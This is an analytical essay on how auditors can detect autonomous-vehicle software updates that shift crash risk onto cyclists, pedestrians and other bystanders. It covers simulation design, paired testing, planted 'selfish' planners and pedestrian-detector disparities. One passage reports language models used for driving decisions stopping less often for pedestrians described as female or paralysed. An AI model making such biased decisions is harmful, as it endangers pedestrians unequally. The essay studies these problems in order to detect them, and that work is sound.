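### Who bears the remaining risk

Waymo's researchers wanted to know whether the software avoided crashes or made them less severe. To measure severity, they calculated each party's probability of serious injury and kept only the higher figure. Suppose a collision carries a 30% risk for the car's occupant and a 10% risk for the person in the other vehicle, and a new version of the software changes both to 20%. The recorded severity falls from 30% to 20%, although the bystander's risk has doubled.

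One of the four less severe Chandler crashes shows why the division matters. A motorcyclist turned left into the car's path, and the software reduced the impact speed from 43 to 35 mph and the highest injury risk from 48% to 37%. That risk was almost certainly the motorcyclist's. In the other three crashes both parties were in cars, so readers cannot tell from the published figures which of them faced the remaining risk. The researchers had already calculated a separate risk for each party, so they could report it without running new simulations.

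The choice of scenes is a harder problem. A car can shift risk only when protecting one person means endangering another, as when it passes between a lorry and a cyclist. The Chandler reconstructions mostly left out traffic not involved in the crash, so most scenes contained no third party onto whom the car could shift risk. In the four cyclist simulations, one original driver had drifted into a cycle lane, two cyclists had crossed the car's path, and one cyclist had been riding on the wrong side. None tested how much room the software leaves when it overtakes. An auditor would have to add scenes that involve overtaking or passing between road users, and vary the speeds and gaps until some ended in collisions.

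### Running each scene twice

With suitable scenes, an auditor can run each one twice and change only the thing under suspicion. The simplest change is the software version.

Second, Waymo could change only the signal that indicates whether anyone is on board, keeping everything else the same, even the car's weight. The car in Santa Monica had just dropped off its passenger. Waymo could re-run that crash with the signal set as if someone were still on board, and check whether the car braked less hard.

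The auditor could also replace a pedestrian with an object of the same size moving along the same path. Hard braking puts a small risk on the occupants and on anyone following, so a car should brake harder for a person than for a cardboard box. The difference in braking indicates how much risk the policy will impose on its users to protect someone outside, and an update that shrinks the difference has reduced that amount. But a box moving like a pedestrian might confuse the software, which has probably never processed one. A better test would leave the simulated sensor data alone and change only the label that the perception software passes to the planner, the part that chooses the car's path.

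Repeating the same scene also makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose 1% of a set of difficult scenes end in a collision with a cyclist, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase, to 1.1%. If each version gets its own random selection of scenes, the number of runs per version is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 155,000

The 1.96 and 0.84 set the same error rates as in the calculations for real crashes, and 0.001 is the difference between the two probabilities. Most of those runs are needed only because some scenes are harder than others and one version may get more of the hard ones. If both versions face the same scenes, with the same sensor noise and the same behaviour by everyone else, most of that variation cancels. With a correlation *ρ* between the two outcomes, the auditor needs

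155,000 × (1 − *ρ*)

pairs. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number to about 15,500 pairs, or 31,000 runs in total instead of 310,000.

In those 15,500 pairs, about 155 scenes would end in a collision under the old version and 170 under the new one. About 146 would end in a collision under both. The evidence for a shift comes from the other scenes, about 24 in which only the new version crashes and nine in which only the old one does. An auditor could watch all 33 to see what the software did differently, which crash statistics can't show.

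The saving depends on the correlation, which the auditor has to measure. At a correlation of 0.5, the test would need about 78,000 pairs. Random variation within the software lowers the correlation, because the same version may behave differently when the same scene is run again. That was not a problem in Chandler, where all five runs of each scene agreed on whether there was a collision.

A collision count still does not measure harm, so the auditor should add up the expected injuries on each side. In this invented example, each version drives through the same 100,000 scenes, all with a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other.

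| | Old version | New version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.10 |
| Cyclists seriously injured, at 20% per collision | 200 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Collisions with the lorry | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Occupants seriously injured, at 10% per collision | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

The update shifted risk onto cyclists, and total injuries rose from 300 to 310. Collisions total 2,000 under both versions, so an auditor who counted only crashes avoided would find no change.

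### Rare scenes and their weights

Few scenes in ordinary traffic are anywhere near as dangerous as these. Importance sampling, which Liu, Yan and colleagues used to test Autoware, makes the dangerous ones more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard formula:

estimated probability = (1/*N*) × Σ *cᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

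*N* is the number of runs, and *cᵢ* is 1 if run *i* ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weight *p*/*q* is the scene's probability on real roads divided by its probability in the simulator. To look for a risk shift, an auditor would replace *cᵢ* with the expected injuries to users and repeat the calculation for bystanders.

The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can distort it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out late on one drive in 10,000, and the auditor makes this happen in 5,000 of 10,000 simulated drives. If the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those 5,000, there will be about 500 collisions, each with a weight of 0.0002. Together they give an estimated probability of 1 in 100,000. The other 5,000 drives are ordinary, with a weight of about 2 each. If one of them ends in a collision, that collision counts as much as 10,000 of the staged ones and multiplies the estimate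 by 21.

If the true probability of a collision on an ordinary drive is one in a million, this will happen in about one audit in 200. The other 199 will slightly underestimate the risk. If only one of two versions has the stray collision, an auditor who looks only at the estimates will report a huge shift that doesn't exist. The auditor should check whether a few runs carry most of the weight before believing any difference between the versions.

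No such warning appears if the sampling misses a type of failure altogether. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains that the method can fail when the simulated scenes do not cover the ones that matter. In a test reported in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), failures occurred in three separate regions. One sampling method missed the third region, and its estimates were clearly wrong when checked against 100 million ordinary simulations.

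An audit of an update is especially prone to this problem. If the auditor searches for dangerous scenes using the old version, the simulator will produce many scenes in which the old version fails and few in which only the new one does, so the update will look safer than it is. Searching with both versions and combining the results would help.

The weights also depend on how often each scene occurs on real roads, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose an update makes the car 20% more likely to hit cyclists at junctions and 10% less likely to hit them elsewhere. If junctions account for 30% of the original risk, cyclists' overall risk falls by 1%. If they account for 40%, it rises by 2%. An error in the traffic data can therefore reverse the finding even when every simulation is accurate.

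### Errors that more runs cannot remove

In the Chandler simulations, the other road user never reacted. Scanlon and colleagues call this conservative, since real people often brake or swerve at the last moment. The assumption is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the software avoids, but it can bias a comparison between two versions of the software. The simulation could overstate the harm from a version that sets off sooner at crossings, because a real pedestrian might step back while the simulated one keeps walking and gets hit. It could understate the harm from a version that passes cyclists more closely, because a real cyclist might swerve into the kerb while the simulated one rides on unharmed.

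Drivers behind the Waymo car are the hardest to simulate. A simulated driver on a fixed path will hit any car that brakes harder than the original did, even if a real driver would have had room to stop. The NIEON comparison left out the three Chandler crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, because neither of the drivers being compared could have prevented them. Leaving them out is fair to the software, but the study therefore has no evidence about drivers behind the car, the bystanders for whom Waymo's real crash record is least reassuring.

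*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) has the same weakness, because the other vehicle follows a fixed path. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way to turn cases from crash databases into simulated scenes automatically. This could supply far more scenes than Chandler did, but *TRACE* leaves pedestrians and cyclists for future work.

CrashSim, described in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulates road users who form an intention, become aware of the danger and then respond. The timing of these stages is closer to that in real crashes than it is with competing methods, which makes the reactions more believable. An auditor would still have to check that people react the same way to a driverless car, and that the simulated reactions change realistically when the car drives differently.

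Injury models introduce another error. For the NIEON comparison, Scanlon and colleagues estimated pedestrians' and cyclists' injuries from a study of accidents in Changsha, China, and used separate models for motorcyclists and car occupants. If the true risk to a cyclist in the invented example is 5% per collision instead of 20%, the two ratios stay at 1.10 and 0.90, because the same error affects both versions. But total injuries fall from 150 to 145, so the update that seemed to increase total harm reduces it. If the update also changes the speed at which the car hits people, the ratios themselves become unreliable, because they then depend on how steeply the model's injury risk rises with speed.

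The simulated car may also differ from the real one. When a cyclist drifts towards the car, an error of a tenth of a second in the simulated reaction time can change the gap between them by 5 centimetres, as much as the whole shift in the lane example. In the NIEON study, Waymo's researchers used unusually long processing delays to avoid overstating the software's performance. That is sensible when judging one version, but when comparing two versions that differ mainly in how quickly they process what they detect, the choice of delay could determine the result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of differences between simulation and reality, cites work devoted to measuring these differences for radar alone.

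An error that affects both versions equally has little effect on the comparison. If the simulator makes all collisions 50% too frequent, the probabilities become 1.5% and 1.65%, and the ratio is still 1.10. But if its sensor model suits the new version better and makes only that version's collisions 10% too rare, the ratio becomes 0.99 and the increase disappears. With 15,500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 percentage points on either side of that wrong ratio. With 100 times as many pairs, it would extend only 0.7 points, and the auditor would confidently rule out a shift that exists.

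Only real driving can correct this kind of error. *Sim2Val* (2025) sets out a method that uses scenes for which there are both real and simulated results:

corrected average = real average − *β* × (simulated average for the same scenes − simulated average for many more scenes)

*β* is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A constant error in the simulator appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. If the real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9 and the auditor can run practically unlimited simulations, the audit needs only 19% as much real driving, so detecting a 5-centimetre change in passing distance would take about 107 real passes under each version instead of 565.

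The method needs real examples of whatever it measures, so it works for passing distances but not for injuries to cyclists, which are too rare. For injuries, the auditor can at least check that the procedure works in principle by running it on a planner built to favor its users over bystanders by a known amount. If the procedure misses this deliberate shift of risk, its failure to find one in a commercial car is only weak evidence that none exists.

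## A planner built to be selfish: testing whether an audit can find a known shift

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) compares three planners in the same simulated traffic: an "ethical" planner, a selfish one that favours its own users, and a standard one that ignores risk. The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), built the selfish planner to show that their ethical one treats pedestrians and cyclists better, not to test audits.

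### Three planners in the same traffic

Ten times a second, each planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds, gives every path a cost and follows the cheapest. Straying from the route or the target speed adds to the cost. The ethical and selfish planners also add a cost for risk, which they calculate for each road user as

risk = *p* × *H*

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the estimated harm, from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, which determines *p*. For *H*, Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to estimate the probability of a serious injury, with separate formulas for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. *H* depends largely on how much the collision changes a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

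Δ*v* = relative speed × *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B)

where *m* is mass. Suppose a 2,000 kg car hits a cyclist, who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. If the car hits a 20,000 kg lorry at the same relative speed, the car's speed changes by 9.1. A planner that counts only the car's own risk therefore has a strong reason to avoid the lorry and a very weak one to avoid the cyclist.

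The selfish planner's risk cost is the car's own risk. The ethical planner's risk cost is a weighted sum of three terms: the average risk of all road users, the average difference in risk between pairs of them, and the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The full design has a fourth term, which gives less weight to people who caused the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues left it out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

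The test used 2,000 scenarios from the public CommonRoad collection, some taken from recorded traffic and others written by hand to be dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but risks to people outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical one.

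*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives exact figures for the harm in simulated accidents. The ethical planner weighted its three terms at 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, the average preferences of 247 people surveyed, whereas the 2022 version weighted them equally. The fourth row of the table is the second row minus the third.

| Total harm over 2,000 scenarios | Standard | Selfish | Ethical |
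|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 12.30 | 8.97 | 9.48 |
| Everyone outside it | 16.38 | 6.57 | 5.73 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | 7.75 | 3.41 | 1.50 |
| People in other vehicles | 8.63 | 3.16 | 4.23 |
| Total | 28.68 | 15.54 | 15.21 |

Replacing the ethical planner with the selfish one lowers harm to the car's users by 5% and raises harm to bystanders by 15%. This is a risk shift, with an S of 0.19. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists more than doubles, but total harm rises by only 2%.

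The choice of baseline could hide the shift. Compared with the standard planner, the selfish one has a user rate ratio of 0.73 and a bystander rate ratio of 0.40. If the standard planner were the previous version of a car's software, an auditor would find that the update made both users and bystanders safer, and bystanders more so. The shift appears only in the comparison with the ethical planner, which is the feasible alternative.

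Watching the cars drive might not reveal the shift either. Geisslinger compared the planned paths and found that the differences between planners "can hardly be noticed in a scenario". A planner's stated aim is also a poor guide to whom it will harm. A version that used only the third term, meant to protect whoever would be worst off, caused 5.10 units of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, more than the selfish planner.

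### Why the risk scores and the accidents disagree

In the 2022 test, bystanders' highest risks were clearly lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, but their total harm in accidents was similar. This is partly because pedestrians and cyclists dominate the highest risks, whereas the accident total also includes many people in other vehicles. In the 2024 figures, people in other vehicles suffered less harm under the selfish planner, which offset some of the additional harm to pedestrians and cyclists. That is plausible because a planner that protects its own users has to avoid hitting other vehicles.

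The measures also gave conflicting results for the car. Its highest risks were lower than those of the other groups, but under the ethical and selfish planners it suffered more harm than everyone outside it combined. Geisslinger mainly attributes this to the car hitting fixed objects and the edge of the road, which the other road users could not do because their paths were set in advance.

The risk scores account for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for errors in the car's sensor data. They also underestimate the chance of collisions on the road, because the predictions of where people will go assign some probability to places outside it.

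A different problem with the accident figures is that there were few accidents. One collision adds at most 1 to a person's harm, so the 1.50 and 3.41 for pedestrians and cyclists could each come from a handful of crashes. Another set of 2,000 scenarios might give a noticeably different ratio. The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary traffic. In a 2023 competition using CommonRoad, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other.

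Detecting the shift from accidents is a harder test for an auditor than detecting it from risk scores. The selfish planner chooses its path by minimising a risk score, so an auditor who uses the same score measures exactly what the planner was built to change. An auditor examining a company's policy will not have a matching score.

### A smaller shift, and one that training failed to produce

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* compares three planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. The egoistic planner counts only the risk to the car, the altruistic one counts only the risk to others, and the collective one averages the two. In one scenario, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited for it to pass.

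Switching from the collective planner to the egoistic one would reverse the changes in risk described earlier, lowering the car's risk by 7 to 8% and raising other people's by 9 to 29%. That gives an S between 0.16 and 0.34, a range that includes the S of the invented policy B. These results are based on risk scores, not crashes, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict the car's actions. The altruistic planner had the worst overall risk score because, compared with the collective planner, it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

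These planners encode their preferences as explicit costs. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) tried to train similar preferences into neural networks by reinforcement learning. Their policies earned points for driving well, and most also had to keep an accumulated risk cost below a limit. This cost covered everyone's risk for the ethical policies, but only the car's for the selfish ones. Li and Okhrin trained the policies on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's public driving data and tested them on 75 others. The table shows the average risk scores for their main design.

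| Cost limit | Car's risk, ethical policy | Car's risk, selfish policy | Others' risk, ethical policy | Others' risk, selfish policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (strictest) | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.099 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.157 |
| 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.119 |

Under the two stricter limits, the selfish policy was worse for everyone, including its own users. Under the loosest limit, it lowered the car's risk and raised other people's, but the rise was small compared with the variation in the scores. Li and Okhrin also trained three simpler designs, making ten pairs of ethical and selfish policies in all, and only two of those pairs had the expected shift.

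Li and Okhrin suggest that driving with more care for others also protects the car. Their comparison of training designs suggests that some of the policies may instead have failed to learn their objective well. In either case, training a policy to be selfish does not guarantee a risk shift. Anyone using such a policy to test an audit must first measure what it does.

### A blind test

Laboratories check their tests with a positive control, a sample that certainly contains what the test should find. A planner with a known shift can serve the same purpose for an audit, provided that the auditors don't know which planner it is. One team would plant the shifts and another would look for them:

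1. The planting team alters one planner to produce versions that raise cyclists' risk by, for example, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%, and lower the users' risk.
2. It also makes versions with changes that do not shift risk, so that the auditors cannot treat every difference as a shift.
3. It measures the true effect of every version, using far more simulations than the auditors will have.
4. The auditors write down their method and their threshold for reporting a shift. They then receive the versions under code names, without knowing how many contain one.
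5. When the auditors have judged every version, the planting team reveals the answers.

For each size of shift, the detection rate is the share of planted shifts that the auditors found. The false-alarm rate is the share of unshifted versions that they wrongly reported as shifted.

Geisslinger and colleagues published their code, so a planting team could start with their planner and mix the two risk costs, weighting the ethical cost by 1 − *w* and the selfish one by *w*. The third step is necessary because halving *w* might not halve the shift, since both costs favour the same path in many scenes.

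The team could create the unshifted versions by limiting the risk allowed on any path. When Geisslinger added such a limit to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to as little as 12.00, but its distribution between groups hardly changed. Reporting a risk shift in this case would be a false alarm.

The auditors can calculate beforehand how often they should detect a shift. The paired simulation described earlier, with 15,500 pairs of runs, had an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in collisions with cyclists. If the random error is the same for increases of other sizes, the expected detection rates are as follows.

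| True increase in collisions with cyclists | Chance that the audit reports an increase |
|---|---|
| 20% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 8% |
| None | 2.5% |

A blind test would show whether a real audit performs as well as calculated. If the true detection rate were 80%, auditors would find 10 or fewer of 20 planted shifts of 10% only about three times in 1,000, so a result that low would almost certainly mean the method has a fault that the calculation left out. Even finding 16 of 20 would leave considerable doubt about the true rate, because the 95% confidence interval would run from 56% to 94%. Estimating the false-alarm rate also takes many versions. Even with no false alarms in 60 unshifted versions, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

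These rates determine how much a negative result should lower a regulator's suspicion. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 30% chance that an update has raised cyclists' risk by 10%, and otherwise expects that it has changed nothing. If the audit in the table finds no increase, that chance falls to 8%. If the suspected increase is 5% instead, the same result lowers the chance only to 24%.

### Shifts that no single number controls

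A shift set by one explicit weight is easier to find than one spread through a neural network if the auditor can read the code. For an auditor who only observes the driving, the difficulty depends on how often the preference affects what the car does, not on where the preference is stored.

An explicit weight applies in every scene, but a network might have learned to favour its users only at certain junctions after dark. If that raises collisions with cyclists by 40% in scenes that account for 5% of all such collisions, the overall increase is 2%, which the audit in the table would report only 8% of the time. An audit of those scenes alone could easily find the increase, but the auditor would have to know which scenes to check, and searching many kinds of scene produces more false alarms.

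Retraining a network also changes its driving, even if the developer's aims stay the same. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points may leave cyclists different amounts of room. If one is more dangerous to cyclists and safer for users, an auditor who reports a shift is right, even though nobody planted it. The planting team should therefore judge the auditors' answers by the effects it measured rather than those it intended.

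A harder test would create shifts the way a real policy might acquire them. Li and Okhrin deducted 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. A planting team could lower the 15-point penalty and retrain, which would leave no single number in the finished network for an auditor to find. For a policy that copies human drivers, the team could remove some of the widest passes from its training recordings. It could also confine the shift to a few kinds of scene.

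Shifts may be hardest to find when they arrive with an improvement. Suppose an update makes the planner react faster, which cuts collisions with cyclists by 10%, but also makes it pass them more closely, which raises the remaining collisions by 10%. The overall rate ratio is 0.99, so a comparison with the previous version would show almost no change, even though the developer could have kept the faster reactions without the closer passes. A good test should include such cases and ask the auditors to compare the update with a version that reacts faster but passes no closer than before.

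Even a difficult test covers only the kinds of shift that the planting team thought of, so the audit's detection rate is probably lower for shifts that nobody has imagined.

None of the three planner studies gave its selfish planners to auditors for a blind test. TUM (2023) reported that the Munich planner had been validated only in simulation and that tests on a research vehicle would follow. The studies of Waymo's deployed cars by Waymo, IIHS and Jang do not report using a planted shift to check their methods either. A company may have run such a test without publishing it.

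An audit of a deployed fleet could include a positive control without putting anyone in danger. The planting team could take real driving logs, subtract 5 centimetres from the recorded gap to cyclists in some of them, add 5 centimetres to the gap on the other side, and ask the auditors to identify the altered logs. This would check the analysis but not the sensors that measured the gaps. To check both, the team could change the car's position on a test track with a dummy cyclist.

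## Pedestrian detectors: testing whether some bystanders are protected less than others

An average over all bystanders can hide a shift of risk that falls entirely on one group. Suppose a fleet injures 95 adult pedestrians and 5 children before an update, and 90 adults and 10 children over the same distance after it. The rate ratio for all pedestrians is 1, but the risk to children has doubled. Crash records are little help with groups this small. Waymo's seven injury crashes with pedestrians, for example, are far too few to divide by age.

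Researchers have instead tested pedestrian detectors, the part of the software that finds people in camera images. Anyone can run a published detector on thousands of street images and count the people it misses. If it misses some kinds of people more often than others, a car that relies on it may brake later for those people.

### Whom the detectors miss

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four public datasets. They labelled the pedestrians' age and sex by hand and used existing labels for skin tone. They left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. A detector draws a box around each person it finds. The researchers counted a person as detected if the overlap between that box and the correct one was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The miss rate is the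 share of people not detected.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 27% | 53% | 8% | 39% |
| RetinaNet | 21% | 49% | 11% | 39% |
| Faster R-CNN | 7% | 28% | 7% | 4% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 8% | 31% | 6% | 4% |
| ALFNet | 37% | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| CSP | 38% | 50% | 61% | 65% |
| MGAN | 34% | 47% | 53% | 55% |
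| PRNet | 45% | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| Average | 27% | 47% | 31% | 39% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by 19.67 percentage points on average. Miss rates for women and men differed by only 1.1 points overall, but at night the rate was 3.5 points higher for women. The night figures for children are less certain, because only 71 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children photographed at night.

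A detector with a larger gap between groups can still be better for the group it misses more. Faster R-CNN missed children four times as often as adults, and CSP missed them only 1.3 times as often as adults, but Faster R-CNN missed far fewer children than CSP did. A company that replaced CSP with Faster R-CNN would improve detection of both groups, but more for adults, so the change would be an unequal benefit.

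The first preprint reported an average skin-tone gap of 7.52 points and put the finding in its title, but the gap is 0.44 points in the published version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025). The gap for children hardly changed, at 20.14 points, and the gap for women is 1.19. In the preprint, YOLOX and RetinaNet had skin-tone gaps of about 30 points, while the other six detectors averaged only 0.24. The skin-tone labels also came from a single dataset with 789 dark-skinned people. When two of eight detectors account for nearly all of an average gap, an auditor should check those two for errors before reporting it.

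The result for children has more support. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found that detectors did clearly worse on children. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to change the type of pedestrian while keeping the town the same. Small bodies always made detection worse. Sex and skin tone made little difference, though the simulated people wore clothes that left only their faces and hands bare.

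Li and colleagues attribute the gap to children filling fewer pixels, and the people the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a new image set for testing detection, estimates that a braking system may have to detect a child one metre tall from 11.9 to 23.3 pixels of height, depending on the camera. Part of the gap may therefore come from the camera rather than from anything the detector learned.

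Newer detectors have gaps too. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (*Beyond Overall Accuracy*, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. On average, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 3.0 points more often than people facing the car. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by about 21 points, compared with 12 for the upper body. The gaps remained when the researchers included only people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain them.

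These gaps also depend on the detector's confidence threshold. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below the threshold. With the larger version of YOLOv12, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 raised the overall miss rate from 6% to 51% and the gap between the two leg positions from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points. A developer might raise the threshold to prevent false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay its braking. Users would have fewer needless hard stops, but the people who were already hardest to detect would lose the most protection, even though nobody had retrained the detector. An auditor therefore has to test at the threshold the company uses.

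### How to run a disparity test

Ordinary street images are a poor basis for comparing groups, because the groups may differ in distance, lighting or surroundings. In a matched test, the auditor uses the same scene twice and changes only the road user.

Suppose an auditor simulates 2,000 crossings, once with an adult on foot and once with an adult in a wheelchair, at the same place and in the same light. The detector finds both people in 1,690 scenes and misses both in 150. It misses only the wheelchair user in 110 scenes and only the walker in 50. The miss rates are 13% and 10%, a difference of 3 points. Only the 160 scenes with different results contribute to that difference, and its standard error is

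√(110 + 50 − (110 − 50)²/2,000) / 2,000 = 0.0063

The 95% confidence interval is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 0.63, or 1.8 to 4.2 points. With separate random scenes for each group, the same miss rates would give a wider interval, from 1.0 to 5.0.

If wheelchair users are one of ten groups tested, the auditor should use 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96 to limit false alarms. The interval then runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the gap is still established. A smaller gap might not be established after this correction. For example, if the detector missed the person pushing a pram but detected the walker in 95 scenes, and did the reverse in 65, the gap would be 1.5 points. The interval would exclude zero with 1.96 standard errors, but with 2.81 it would run from −0.3 to 3.3 points.

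When comparing children with adults, the auditor has to choose whether to match them by distance or by height in the image. At the same distance, a child looks smaller than an adult, and the test measures how much less protection the child gets, which is the result relevant to risk on the road. If the auditor moves the child closer until both have the same height in the image, the test shows whether anything besides size causes the gap.

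Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, applied the matched design to decisions instead of detection. An American study had found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for drivers to yield, and the team worried that language models used for driving might copy human prejudice. A separate AI model wrote short descriptions of street images in which a pedestrian was about to cross. The team checked the descriptions by hand, kept 3,157, added a phrase about the pedestrian, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

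Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of the scenarios when the text did not mention sex, but in only 61% when it described the pedestrian as female. It stopped in 10% when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. The other models stopped nearly every time for most groups. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, a small but statistically significant difference.

None of these was a deployed driving system, and a car's camera does not produce a written statement that someone is paralysed. Some of the smallest differences may also be due to chance. The 13 disability labels alone make 78 pairs, of which about four would differ at the 5% level even if the labels had no effect. Chance cannot explain Qwen-3's results, where almost every pair differed. The simplest remedy is to keep details such as disability out of the planner's input, but this takes some care, because the model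 that wrote the descriptions included the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked to.

Matched tests can also cover a whole driving system. *AETHER* (2026) ran four driving models through reconstructed real scenes, once with traffic that replayed its recorded path and once with traffic that could react. With reactive traffic, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell by 28 percentage points. Under replay, nearly all of the collisions with other vehicles that were not the tested car's fault were rear-end crashes, and the car had braked hard just before only 6% of them. An audit of crossings should therefore use reactive traffic.

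In the same tests, at-fault collisions rose by 4 points over 656 pairs, with an interval of −2 to 10. If a comparison of adults and children varied as much, detecting a 4-point gap with 80% power would take about 3,000 pairs. *AETHER* also includes scripted crossings in which a pedestrian or rider enters the lane at a set time before the car arrives. An auditor could run each crossing with an adult, a child and a wheelchair user.

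Few datasets label the relevant groups of people, which also limits tests on recorded images. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) found that widely used video datasets have no labels for children, older people or wheelchair users, and identified only one public dataset that labels all three.

### Automatic braking and reflective clothing

Track tests measure the whole sequence from camera to brakes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the dummy's clothes, the street lighting and the side it crossed from, and used high beams in two of the 26 conditions. They did 167 runs in all. Some runs used black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, where the strips help human drivers recognise a moving person.

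This table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction with low beams. A reduction of 100% means the car did not hit the dummy.

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
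| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have registered separate bright segments instead of a person. The Honda had earned the second-highest grade in IIHS's earlier night tests, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. A system can therefore do well with a standard dummy and fail with a person dressed differently. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly for them.

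Each condition had at most three runs, and the researchers did no significance tests. Road workers' clothing is also usually fluorescent, not black. The American motoring organisation AAA addressed the clothing problem in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), which tested four newer cars at the same speed using a real high-visibility shirt and trousers. The table shows how many of five night runs ended without a collision.

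| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Judging by the total, the clothing seems to make no difference or to help slightly. But the total obscures the result for the Accord, which gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five high-visibility runs. Five runs are too few to be sure that the clothing made a difference for the Accord. If clothing had no effect and the car avoided the dummy in two of ten runs, the dummy would be wearing the same type of clothing in both of those runs 44% of the time.

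An auditor could learn more from each run by recording when the car starts to brake, not only whether it hits the dummy. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* did this for 5,894 IIHS runs with 212 vehicles, using the time to collision when the car gave a warning and when it started to brake.

### From a missed image to an injury

A miss in one image rarely injures anyone, because the camera takes many images a second. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing someone directly in front of the car is more serious than missing someone in a distant crowd, although a standard miss rate can count both equally.

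Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and misses are independent from one image to the next. At the average miss rates in Li and colleagues' preprint, the detector would need an average of 1/(1 − 0.27), or about 1.4, images to find an adult and 1.9 to find a child. The gap of 20 percentage points would delay detection of the child by about half an image, or 0.05 seconds.

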